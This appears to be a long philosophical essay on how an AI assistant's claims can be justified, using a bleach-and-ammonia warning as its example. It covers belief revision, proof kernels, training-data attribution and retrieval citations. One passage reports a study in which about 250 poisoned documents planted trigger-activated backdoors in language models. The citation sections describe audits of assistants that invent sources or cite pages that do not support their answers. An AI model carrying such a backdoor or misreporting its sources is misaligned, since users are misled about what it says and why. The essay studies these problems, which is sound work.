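Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives two conditions that the accepted claims must meet. They must include everything that the recorded reasons call for, and each must have a noncircular argument behind it. Suppose that the system has a reason to trust the poison centres if it trusts the chemistry textbooks, and a reason to trust the textbooks if it trusts the poison centres. A user can enter both reasons, and Doyle remarks that most problems produce such circles quite naturally. But if these are the only reasons, the system accepts neither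 claim. If the user then enters laboratory measurements as a premise that supports the textbooks, the system accepts both. If the measurements turn out to be fraudulent and the user removes them, the system drops both. Without the requirement for a noncircular argument, the two claims could have kept supporting each other after the measurements were removed.

The ban covers only the structure of the support, and the system doesn't check the premises. It doesn't represent what its claims mean, so the main program has to mark which ones are contradictions. When a contradiction turns up, a separate procedure looks for a default assumption to drop, but it never drops a premise. If the contradiction follows from premises alone, the system leaves it in place.

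Peter Gärdenfors thought this bookkeeping was a waste of effort. In the passages that Doyle quotes, he says that keeping track of where beliefs came from is "intellectually extremely costly" and that people seldom have to withdraw a justification. He and Gilbert Harman also pointed to experiments in which people forgot the reasons for their beliefs, and often kept the beliefs after the original evidence had been discredited. On Gärdenfors's approach, a program needs only a consistent set of beliefs and a ranking that determines which to give up first. When it has to revise them, it makes the smallest change it can.

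Gärdenfors argued that the ranking can even partly replace recorded reasons. Suppose a program believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then has to give up the belief that it is raining. If it holds "if Oscar is wearing his hat, it is raining" more firmly than "if it isn't raining, Oscar is wearing his hat", it also gives up the belief about the hat. With the opposite ranking, it keeps that belief. So the ranking shows whether the rain was the program's reason for believing that Oscar was wearing his hat. But Gärdenfors admitted that on this definition three beliefs could each be a reason for the next, in a circle, so following the ranking does not always lead back to a premise.

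Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had never compared how much computation the two approaches need. When the reasons include no default assumptions, update time grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs. Default assumptions can make it grow exponentially, but so can a ranking, even a fixed one. A ranking that carries all the information in the reasons will also have to change about as often as they do. Doyle also saw no reason why a useful program should share human forgetfulness.

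His most helpful reply is that a program can record its reasons, and use them to explain itself, without requiring every belief to have a foundation. The dispute had conflated these two issues. His reply seems right, so an auditor should want the record whichever theory of justification she favours. Language models are much closer to Gärdenfors's believer, since they keep no such record. If a safety leaflet in the training text turns out to be forged, the developer cannot remove the conclusions that depended on it by deleting one entry.

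### The same rules, read two ways

Doyle's ban has an exact mathematical counterpart. Suppose that a system has a set of claims and a set of rules. A rule P/c allows the claim c to follow from a set of premises P. An axiom is simply a rule whose set of premises is empty. For any set of claims X, let

T(X) = {c : some rule P/c has all its premises in X}.

T(X) is the set of claims that one application of the rules yields from X. It always includes the axioms, which need no support from X. A set X is a fixed point if T(X) = X, meaning that X contains exactly the claims that one application of the rules yields from it. Adding claims to X never removes any from T(X), so, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, T has a least fixed point, which is contained in all the others, and a greatest one, which contains all the others.

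Take two claims, p and q, and two rules: p follows from q, and q follows from p. There are no axioms. Then

- T(∅) = ∅
- T({p}) = {q}
- T({q}) = {p}
- T({p, q}) = {p, q}.

So there are two fixed points. The least is the empty set, where neither claim is accepted, and the greatest is {p, q}, where both are.

Now take an infinite series of claims c₀, c₁, c₂, and so on, again with no axioms, where each claim follows only from the next. The empty set is a fixed point, because no claim follows from it. The whole series is another, because it contains the premise of every claim in it. There are no other fixed points. If a fixed point contains one of the claims, it must contain every later claim, since each claim's only support is the next one, and every earlier claim, since those follow from it. Choosing the least fixed point therefore means rejecting the entire series, and choosing the greatest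 means accepting all of it.

We reach the least fixed point by starting with nothing, adding the axioms, and then repeatedly adding what follows from them. We reach the greatest by starting with every claim and repeatedly removing those with no surviving support. Claims supported only by one another in a circle therefore belong to the greatest fixed point but not the least.

A foundationalist will choose the least fixed point. Coherentists and infinitists both need a larger set, though neither would accept the greatest fixed point as it stands. An infinitist accepts an unending series of reasons but rejects a circle, because it repeats its reasons. If there are only finitely many claims, she gets nothing beyond the least fixed point, since any chain that doesn't reach an axiom must eventually repeat a claim. A coherentist accepts the circle in which p and q support each other, but their negations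 can support each other too. If we add the rules that not-p follows from not-q and not-q from not-p, the greatest fixed point contains p, q and both their negations. Requiring consistency doesn't determine which pair to accept, because {p, q} and {not-p, not-q} are each consistent fixed points. Sextus made the same complaint about assumptions, that an opponent can just as well assume the opposite.

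The least fixed point avoids this problem but has two others. If a system has no axioms, its least fixed point is always empty, which matches the sceptic's conclusion that no claims are justified because none are basic. If the system has axioms, the least fixed point includes them all without examination. For example, if "bleach and ammonia are safe to mix" is an axiom, the least fixed point includes it and everything that follows from it. We can use the mathematics to work out what each fixed point would include, but not to decide which fixed point is correct or which axioms to start with.

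### A check that has gone out of date

In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), the computer scientists Jade Alglave and Patrick Cousot apply the least fixed point to AI agents and set out when a system may rely on a message and act on it. In their running example, an agent is helping a woman called Oma renew her passport. It checks her draft application and records that the draft is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The message "ready" is still in the text that the agent works from, and it is still true of the draft that the agent checked, but it no longer justifies submitting the edited draft.

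To deal with such cases, Alglave and Cousot keep three sets of facts and rules apart and compute what follows from each. One holds the accepted knowledge about the subject, such as the current passport rules. Another holds what the system has extracted from its sources. The third holds the messages in the agent's current context, all of which count as facts within that set. So if an assistant has already written that a mixture gives off toxic gas, it can use that sentence as a starting point for whatever it writes next, but the sentence's presence in the context does not make it reliable. Before a claim counts as reliable, all three sets must support it without also supporting its negation, the system must be asserting it, and there must be an established link between the claim and a source that supports it. A separate check of the record of events determines whether anything, such as Oma's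 edit, has made the evidence out of date.

A chain can also go wrong when a system stores less than it was given. Suppose Oma gives an app two scans of her old passport, one sharp and one too blurred to read, and the app reduces both to the same thumbnail. The thumbnail shows that the app received an image, but not whether the digits were legible. When a system treats different claims as the same item, it may link unrelated rules and reach a conclusion that the original rules did not allow. An axiom that was true when someone wrote it can lose its support in this way, even if its wording stays the same.

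The accepted knowledge itself comes from whoever builds the application, and Alglave and Cousot say that their method neither constructs nor verifies it. If the builders are unsure, they can supply a cautious set of facts and rules and a generous one, with the true set somewhere between them. A claim that follows from the cautious set is justified, one that doesn't follow even from the generous set is not, and anything in between stays unresolved. But somebody still has to vouch for both sets, so the agent's chain ends much as MYCIN's did, in knowledge that people entered and the system cannot justify.

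### What a checked proof rests on

Mathematics should be the best case for axioms, because mathematicians have spent more than a century writing theirs down. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step.

Consider a very small theorem, that 0 + n = n for every natural number n:

`theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n`

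Lean defines addition by two equations, n + 0 = n and n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1. The theorem 0 + n = n is neither of these, so it needs a proof. For n = 0, the first equation gives 0 + 0 = 0. If the theorem holds for some number k, the second equation gives 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1, so it holds for k + 1 too. By induction, it holds for every natural number.

Lean checks this with a fairly small program called the kernel, which applies a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel must check any result that the rest of Lean produces, including a proof found by automated search. Anyone who asks "how do you know?" about a step can therefore ask about the kernel instead of reading the proof. Programmers have written independent checkers for the same proofs, which make an undetected bug less likely, but somebody has to trust these programs too.

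Lean will also list the axioms that a theorem depends on. A direct proof of the little theorem uses none, so its chain ends in the definitions and the kernel's rules. The proof in Lean's library that every statement is either true or false depends on three axioms, including the axiom of choice, which mathematicians once argued about bitterly. Users can also add their own axioms. If someone declared as an axiom that mixing bleach and ammonia is harmless, Lean would accept a one-line proof of that claim, but the list would name the axiom. Sextus's objection to assumptions still stands, but readers can see what is being assumed.

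The definitions deserve as much attention as the axioms. Lean accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0 in the natural numbers, because they include no negative numbers and Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero. The proof is correct, but it will mislead a reader who takes the minus sign in its everyday sense. Lean's kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person who understands both the formal statement and the intended claim has to judge whether they match, and for a theorem at the edge of research this may mean reading a long series of definitions.

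One might still hope that a sufficiently good system could vouch for itself. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a related result about AI systems. Call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know", and trusted if its users assume that it is accurate. Now write a program that asks the system whether the program itself will halt. If the system says yes, the program runs for ever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system can't say yes, since that would make its answer false. So the program stops, and users who trust the system can prove that it does, but the system cannot tell them so. (This is the simplest version, in which the system always gives an answer and is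 not random.)

By Panigrahy and Sharan's strict definition, one such failure shows that the system is not a human-level reasoner. That is a lot to conclude from a contrived program, and the result doesn't prevent anyone from trusting a system's answers about bleach. The result matters to the regress because users can take "the system is accurate" as an axiom, but the system itself cannot state everything that follows from it.

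A large release of mathematics by OpenAI in October 2026 shows why it matters whether a chain reaches a kernel. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could contain issues. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen more.

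A kernel catches mistakes such as sign errors. If a result has a Lean proof, a sceptical mathematician can run the check, read the list of axioms and concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Otherwise, she has to follow the argument line by line or trust somebody who has. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's earlier, smaller release in August was more uniform, with Lean proofs for all ten results and no use of "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of an unproved step.

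The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of how it prepared the ten proofs. The model found the arguments, people worked with it to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the formal versions. So the Lean proofs, unlike MYCIN's explanations, do not record how the model reached its results. In mathematics this hardly matters, because a valid proof supports its theorem however anyone came to believe it, and a mathematician who has checked the proof no longer has to rely on the model. If the model also wrote the formal statement, though, a person still needs to compare it with the original problem. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the October release seem to have had something similar in mind. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports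 that they asked for formal proofs wherever possible but held that people must still understand the results and take responsibility for what they publish.

This treatment helps much less with the bleach warning. A chemist could write down the three premises about hypochlorite and chloramines as axioms, and Lean could confirm that the warning follows from them. That would settle doubts about the logic, but the doubt is about the chemistry, and Lean can't test whether the premises are true. Someone could still ask "how do you know?" about each of the three axioms.

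### Written principles

Developers now publish documents that look like axioms for an assistant's conduct, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both include guidance on how an assistant should treat requests that could lead to harm.

Suppose a user asks for cleaning advice and the assistant first warns him about toxic gas. If he asks why the warning came first, the assistant could reply that its developer wants it to mention serious dangers promptly. If he asks why it follows that principle, the answer is that the developer chose it and trained the model accordingly. The chain can properly end there, because the developer is entitled to decide, within the law, how its product should behave, and the document records what it decided. The user may still think the principle is bad, but he would then be questioning whether the developer chose well, since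 he already knows why the assistant acts as it does.

He knows this only if the principle affected the answer. A tester could check whether it did by training or instructing otherwise similar models with and without the principle and seeing whether the warning changes.

If the user asks instead how the assistant knows that the gas is toxic, the developer's document cannot end the chain of justification, even if it lists bleach and ammonia as a dangerous combination. The developer can decide that the assistant is supposed to give a warning, but chloramine's toxicity doesn't depend on that decision. The document is only testimony about the chemistry, and is as reliable as the evidence its writers had. A principle requiring the assistant to be accurate can't end the chain either, because it sets an aim, and only a comparison with the facts would show how often the assistant achieves it.

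Alglave and Cousot build the same distinction into Oma's passport agent. A message that the draft passed its checks cannot also count as permission to submit it. Permission needs a separate message or event. Oma can give permission just by saying so, but she cannot make a blurred photograph acceptable to the passport office that way.

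## Can the chain end in the training data?

Chemists learned that chloramine is toxic by making the gas and measuring its effects, not by reasoning from axioms, and doctors learned it by treating people who had breathed it. Some of them wrote papers and safety leaflets, and developers trained the assistant on a large collection of text that probably includes such writing. So perhaps the user's questions can end with the answer that people found out the mixture is dangerous and the assistant learned it from them.

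### Training text as testimony

We get most of our knowledge from other people. A man who has never smelled chloramine can know it is dangerous if a nurse has told him so, and she knows because she has treated patients. On one common view, testimony transmits knowledge, so his belief inherits the justification hers had. On this view, the chain of justification passes through her words and ends with what she saw.

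The proposal is that training text transmits its writers' evidence in the same way. The strongest version doesn't require the model to believe anything. In philosopher Jennifer Lackey's well-known example, a teacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because she thinks her pupils should learn the best-supported theory. The pupils come to know something she doesn't believe. If that is possible, perhaps a model can pass knowledge from toxicologists to householders without having any beliefs.

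The teacher at least intends to inform the class, and most accounts of testimony require that intention. Current AI systems probably lack it, so Bell (2026) recommends in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that we reason about them as if they were human testifiers where the comparison is useful, without claiming that they are.

Philosophers have also long disputed whether testimony can ever be a basic source of justification. Reductionists say it can't, because a hearer needs other evidence that the speaker is reliable. Their opponents say a hearer may believe what he is told unless he has a reason not to. Bell asks whether the dispute applies to what AI systems tell us, but it also applies to the text they learn from. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting a careless writer's next word as much as a careful one's. If the reductionists are right, someone other than the model must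 have evidence that the writers were reliable. The obvious candidate is the developer who selected the text, and the user can then ask how she selected it.

### Sellars's dilemma

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that anything is simply "given" to us as a foundation for knowledge. Philosophers now usually state his argument as a dilemma:

1. An input either has propositional content (it represents something as being so) or it doesn't.
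2. If it has no propositional content, it can cause a claim but cannot justify it.
3. If it has propositional content, it can justify a claim only if it has justification itself.
4. So no input can justify a claim without needing justification itself.

Step 2 assumes that a reason must be something that could be true and could make something else likely to be true. A blow to the head might cause someone to believe it is Tuesday, but the blow wouldn't be evidence of what day it is.

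A gradient update, the basic step of training, looks like a clear case of an input without content. For a document z, the update is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(z, θ_old),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the model's loss, which is lower when it predicts the document better. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss changes with each parameter, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose that a leaflet contains the words "releases toxic gas", and that the model gives "gas" a probability of 0.20 after the first two. Its loss on that word is −log 0.20, or about 1.61. If an update raises the probability to 0.21, the loss falls to about 1.56.

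The update is a long list of small changes to numbers. It isn't true or false, and it doesn't represent anything about ammonia. If the document had called the mixture harmless, the same rule would have made "harmless" more probable. So the update can explain why the assistant gives the warning, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to believe the warning.

A training document has the opposite problem. The leaflet does say that the mixture is dangerous, which would support the assistant's warning if true. But the leaflet's claim needs support as much as the assistant's does, so the user can ask how the leaflet's writer knew.

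Many foundationalists reply to Sellars by rejecting step 3. They say that a visual experience represents a tomato as being in front of you, yet it makes no sense to ask what justifies you in having the experience. This reply may work for tomatoes, but it doesn't work for leaflets, because it does make sense to ask what justified a writer in printing a warning.

Others reject step 2 by appealing to direct awareness. On this view, someone in pain is aware of the pain itself, and this awareness can justify her belief that she is in pain without itself being a belief. The view would apply to a gradient update only if the model were aware of something during training, and nothing in the update rule suggests that it is. Reliabilists also reject step 2, because a process can be reliable without having any content. On their view, the chain would end in the model's track record, not in the training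 text.

The most promising reply for training data is that the leaflet does need support but may have it. Its writer may have relied on a toxicologist, who relied on her own measurements. The chain would then pass through the leaflet and end in those measurements. But this reply helps the assistant only if its warning depends on what such people wrote.

### Estimating what a document changed

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines training-data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given a different weight. The direct method is to delete the document, retrain the model and compare the results, but this would take a complete training run for every document. Even selective checks require a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how models learn grammar, reports that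 checking its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 hours of processor time.

Influence functions estimate the answer from a model that someone has already trained. The method has four steps:

1. Choose an output z′, such as the bleach warning, and calculate how the loss on it would change with each parameter. This gives the gradient ∇L(z′).
2. Calculate the same kind of gradient, ∇L(z), for a training document z.
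3. Predict how the parameters would move if the document were missing. With n documents, they would move by roughly (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z). Here H, the Hessian, is a table of numbers that describes how the average training loss curves around the model's current parameters.
4. Combine this movement with the gradient from step 1 to predict the change in the loss on the output.

Leaving out the constant 1/n, the document's influence on the output is

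I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive score means that removing the document would make the output less probable.

We can check the third step by hand on a model with a single parameter. Suppose four thermometers in a room read 18, 19, 20 and 27 degrees, and we choose the estimate θ that minimises the average of ½(x − θ)² over the readings x. This estimate is the mean, 21. For the reading of 27, the gradient is 21 − 27 = −6, and H is 1. The method predicts that dropping this reading would change the estimate by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of the other three readings is 19, so the true change is −2. The prediction is 25% too small because we removed a quarter of the readings. With a thousand readings, the error from dropping one would be about 0.1%.

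For a language model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compare three approximations in *Under the Influence*. One ignores the curvature, another estimates it from compressed gradients, and the third builds it from smaller tables for the model's layers. The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. The usual fixes make the formula well defined again, but it no longer measures exactly what would happen without the document.

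Even a perfect answer to that question could mislead an auditor. If a thousand leaflets contain the bleach warning, removing any one will change almost nothing, so each may get a score near zero. The assistant's warning may still depend on the leaflets as a group, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that removing single documents tends to miss such group effects.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

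In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare how two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answer factual questions and do simple mathematics. For each model, they ranked 5 million passages from the pretraining text by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

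The 500 most influential passages contained the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. Ruis and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model being asked harder questions, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened. The top 500 almost never contained the answers to the mathematical questions, although answers to many of the individual steps appeared elsewhere in the sample.

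Instead, they found passages that showed how to do the calculation. The slope of a line through two points is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Passages explaining this in code or mathematics appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. The factual questions mostly showed no such pattern.

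If this is right, the regress runs differently for different claims. A user who asks where the assistant got "toxic gas" might find a document that says so, but one who asks where it got the quantity of chloramine from two particular bottles might find only worked examples in chemistry and arithmetic. Those examples don't state the answer, so the user has to ask whether their method is sound and whether the model applied it correctly. However, the researchers searched only a sample of the pretraining text and ignored later training. They acknowledge that rare documents outside the sample could have mattered more, though they think this unlikely.

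Finding a document that states a fact also doesn't show that the model learned the fact from it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 160 billion tokens. An ordinary keyword search was better than their influence method at finding passages that stated a fact. They then gave the model one more training step on each passage and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. The passages from the influence method raised the probability over two and a half times as much as those from the keyword search.

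Some of the influential passages don't state the relevant fact. The model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California, and didn't mention Shumye's death. Perhaps the model predicted the city from the Ethiopian name. For a question about another man's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which is a decent but inconclusive reason to answer "Dutch". Chang and colleagues also found that influential passages stated the relevant fact more often as models got larger and trained for longer, so this gap may be smaller in current systems.

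Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it has not closed, though the models tested were fairly small. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took points early in training where a model had just learned a set of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They then repeated the preceding stretch of training without the documents that mentioned both terms in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy stayed at least 30 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from earlier training, which they left unchanged. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for Persian, where a model still got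 many facts right after the removal of every sentence that paired the two terms.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions in a case where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained one small model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences supporting certain facts. For the facts that only the first model had learned, they checked whether the influence scores picked out the missing sentences. At best, 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both of a fact's terms in one collection, and 26 per cent did in the other, Wikipedia. For one method, 66 per cent of the top ten from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the terms. Some weren't complete sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

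It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the model and how much from the method. A model may learn capitals partly from sentences that only mention Paris, because they make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city. But a faulty approximation could also produce such a list. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view of what influenced a model, so an auditor should be wary of a list that only one method supports.

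### Matching the words

A different approach is to search the training text for the model's exact words. The Allen Institute for AI built a tool for this, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training text is public. For the largest of them, this means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes these steps:

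1. It finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training text.
2. It keeps the ones that are long and contain unusual words, up to about one for every twenty tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the whole answer.

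This takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer because the institute sorts the training text in advance, much like a book's index. In one example, an OLMo model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool highlights the words and shows documents containing them, often with the address of the original page, so the user can judge whether the page is trustworthy.

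A match shows that the words were in the training text. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. For example, the sentence "it's a myth that mixing bleach and ammonia releases toxic gas" contains the assistant's warning word for word, so the tool could show it as a match even though it denies the warning.

Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. On longer pieces of code, the renaming broke up the matching text and the true source no longer came first. The same would happen if the model had learned about chloramine from a leaflet in another language. This is plausible, since Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to their English questions in influential passages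 in languages such as Spanish or Portuguese.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) lists tracing an answer to training data, along with written reasoning and citations, among the ways a language model might have a justification for the answer, but leaves open which of these are valid. Neither kind of tracing seems to be enough by itself. An influence score can suggest that a document helped produce the warning, and a match can show that a document contains its words. Neither shows that the document gives good reason to believe the warning, so someone still has to read the document.

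### Do the data deserve the role?

Even if the warning comes from documents that state it, their writers may not have been in a position to know. Mixing bleach with ammonia mainly produces chloramines, but popular warnings often say it produces chlorine gas, which is the danger when bleach is mixed with an acid. Most people who repeat the mistake have never measured the gas, so following the chain back through their pages leads to other pages rather than to an observation.

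Copying makes this worse, because the training objective doesn't distinguish a copy from an independent report. Suppose that a sentence about the mixture appears n times in the training text, ending with "toxic" k times and with "harmless" the rest. If the model gives "toxic" the probability p and "harmless" the probability 1 − p, its total loss on these words is

−k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = k/n. If thirty chemists independently write "toxic", and ninety websites copy one person's "harmless", the best prediction gives "toxic" a probability of only 30/120, or one quarter. A sensible reader would count thirty witnesses against one.

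Real models do better than this calculation suggests. They can use the surrounding words to distinguish a chemistry textbook from a joke site, and they learn from related facts about chlorine compounds. Developers also filter their data and remove many duplicates. But it is much harder to recognise that ninety differently worded pages all depend on one source. The same problem affects citations on the live web.

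Some of the training text now comes from other models. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* notes that developers often improve a model's reasoning by training it on reasoning that a stronger model wrote. If the user asks where the weaker model got its explanation of chloramine, the answer may be the stronger model, and he then has to ask where that model got it. The longer chain can still reach a laboratory. But suppose that an assistant invents a detail about the gas, a blogger copies it, and the developer trains the next version on the blog. A matching tool could then trace the new version's claim to the blog in its training data, but nobody ever observed what the blog describes.

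People can also plant documents in the training data deliberately. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, studies such attacks. In a summary of the study, Davies and Gal (2025), two members of the team, report that as few as 250 malicious documents could give a model a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger one trained on over 20 times as much data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

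Anthropic describes these as simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviours. The finding doesn't show that 250 documents could make an assistant call the bleach mixture safe, which would require overcoming a great deal of accurate text about a familiar danger. But it undermines one defence of training data, that there is too much of it for a few bad documents to matter. A developer who wants to offer the data as a foundation needs to know something about where it came from, as well as how much of it there is.

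### When the assistant cannot name its documents

People, like an assistant with no index to its training text, often cannot name their sources. A woman may remember that mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous long after she has forgotten the leaflet that taught her this. Many philosophers think she still knows it, because memory can preserve a belief's justification after the original evidence is gone. If people had to name their sources to know something, much of what we ordinarily count as knowledge would not qualify.

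The comparison gives the assistant only limited support. When the woman read the leaflet, she could consider whether it looked official and fitted what she already knew before accepting it. Her memory preserves a justification that she once had. In training, an update made the leaflet's words more probable, but it isn't clear that the model ever had a justification that its parameters could preserve. A defender of the testimony proposal can say that the toxicologist had a justification and that the model only has to pass it on. In that case the warning must depend on what toxicologists wrote, and the assistant cannot establish that it does just by saying so.

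An auditor who wants to know more needs access to the training text and preferably to the model, and usually only the developer has both. Disclosure laws may give her a description of the data, but that won't show what the warning depended on. Because the claim appears in so many places, looking for one responsible document is probably the wrong approach. She would learn more by training two smaller models, one with and one without a whole group of documents, such as everything from poison centres and chemistry textbooks. If the model trained without them still gave the warning, she would know that other text was enough to produce it. If it didn't, she would have evidence that, at least in a model of that size, the warning depended on text from people in a position to know.

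## Can the chain end in retrieved sources?

An auditor who wants to trace the bleach warning through training data usually needs the developer's help. A retrieved page is much easier to examine. The user can follow the assistant's link to the poison centre's page and check whether it warns against the mixture.

### From query to citation

Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a user asks whether he can clean a bath with bleach and ammonia together, a typical system works like this:

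1. It turns the question into a search query, such as "mixing bleach and ammonia".
2. A search program scores stored passages against the query, by the words they share or by a numerical measure of similar meaning, and picks the highest-scoring ones.
3. The system places these passages next to the question in the text that the model works from.
4. The model writes an answer one token at a time, with the passages in view.
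5. The model or another program attaches citations that link sentences to passages.

Retrieval programs can discard nearly all the source text before a model starts writing, and the user doesn't see what they discarded. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) used a system that cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens, fetched 30 chunks for each question, reordered them and gave the model the top five.

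Some systems write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it, so their citations can't show what the answer was based on. Even when a system retrieves passages first, the model may instead answer from what it learned in training.

A citation can therefore fail in four ways. The source may not exist. It may exist but not say what the assistant claims. It may support the claim, but the model may not have used it. Or the model may have used it, but the source may be wrong.

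### Missing pages and missing support

Models without a search tool often invent sources. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) tested five models on medical questions and found that the four without web access gave valid web addresses only 40 to 70 per cent of the time. The fifth, GPT-4 with a search engine, did not invent addresses. The researchers explain in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* that it searched for relevant pages before it wrote. Search may not remove the problem completely, though. A 2025 toolkit from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) lists invented sources and links among the failures of news assistants.

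A real source that doesn't contain the claim takes longer to catch than an invented one, whose link leads nowhere. Researchers measure this kind of failure with citation recall, the share of an answer's sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Suppose an answer states in three sentences that the mixture gives off chloramine, that chloramine can damage the lungs, and that opening a window makes the room safe. The first two sentences each have one citation that fully supports them and one that doesn't, and the third has none. Recall is then 2/3 and precision is 2/4, but neither reflects the fact that the unsupported sentence is the one that could get someone hurt.

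Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used these measures in an early audit of four commercial products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. They put 1,450 queries to each and had people judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of sentences, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect this was because some products copied closely from web pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

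Two more audits followed in 2025. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, put 800 medical questions to seven models. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and checks them against the cited sources. An earlier version agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88 per cent of the time. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported, and some sources contradicted the answers that cited them. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Both figures can be right only if the answers were very short or the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of them. If each statement had an independent 30 per cent chance of being unsupported, about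 83 per cent of five-statement answers would contain at least one.

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to 30 questions about the news, generated by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31 per cent of the answers, including unsupported claims, missing sources and false statements about where information came from. Gemini's rate was 72 per cent, and the others were all below 25 per cent. The questions included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have given the assistants extra chances to name the wrong outlet. The journalists also worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants were asked to use.

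These three audits used different questions and standards, so they can't be read as a trend. When the BBC repeated its own test, the share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The products in all three audits are more than a year old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current rates.

A poorly supported claim can still be true. The EBU's journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20 per cent of answers, and significant sourcing problems in more. A true sentence may have the wrong link beside it. The user then loses the reason the assistant offered but may be able to find a better one.

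### Support without use

Suppose that the link works and the page says what the assistant claims. The page may still have had no effect on the answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- the system retrieved the document
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Ordinary audits check whether a cited web page supports an AI's assertion, but not whether the page affected what the AI asserted. The distinction between stated and operative reasons applies here too, because the page is a stated reason and may not be the operative one.

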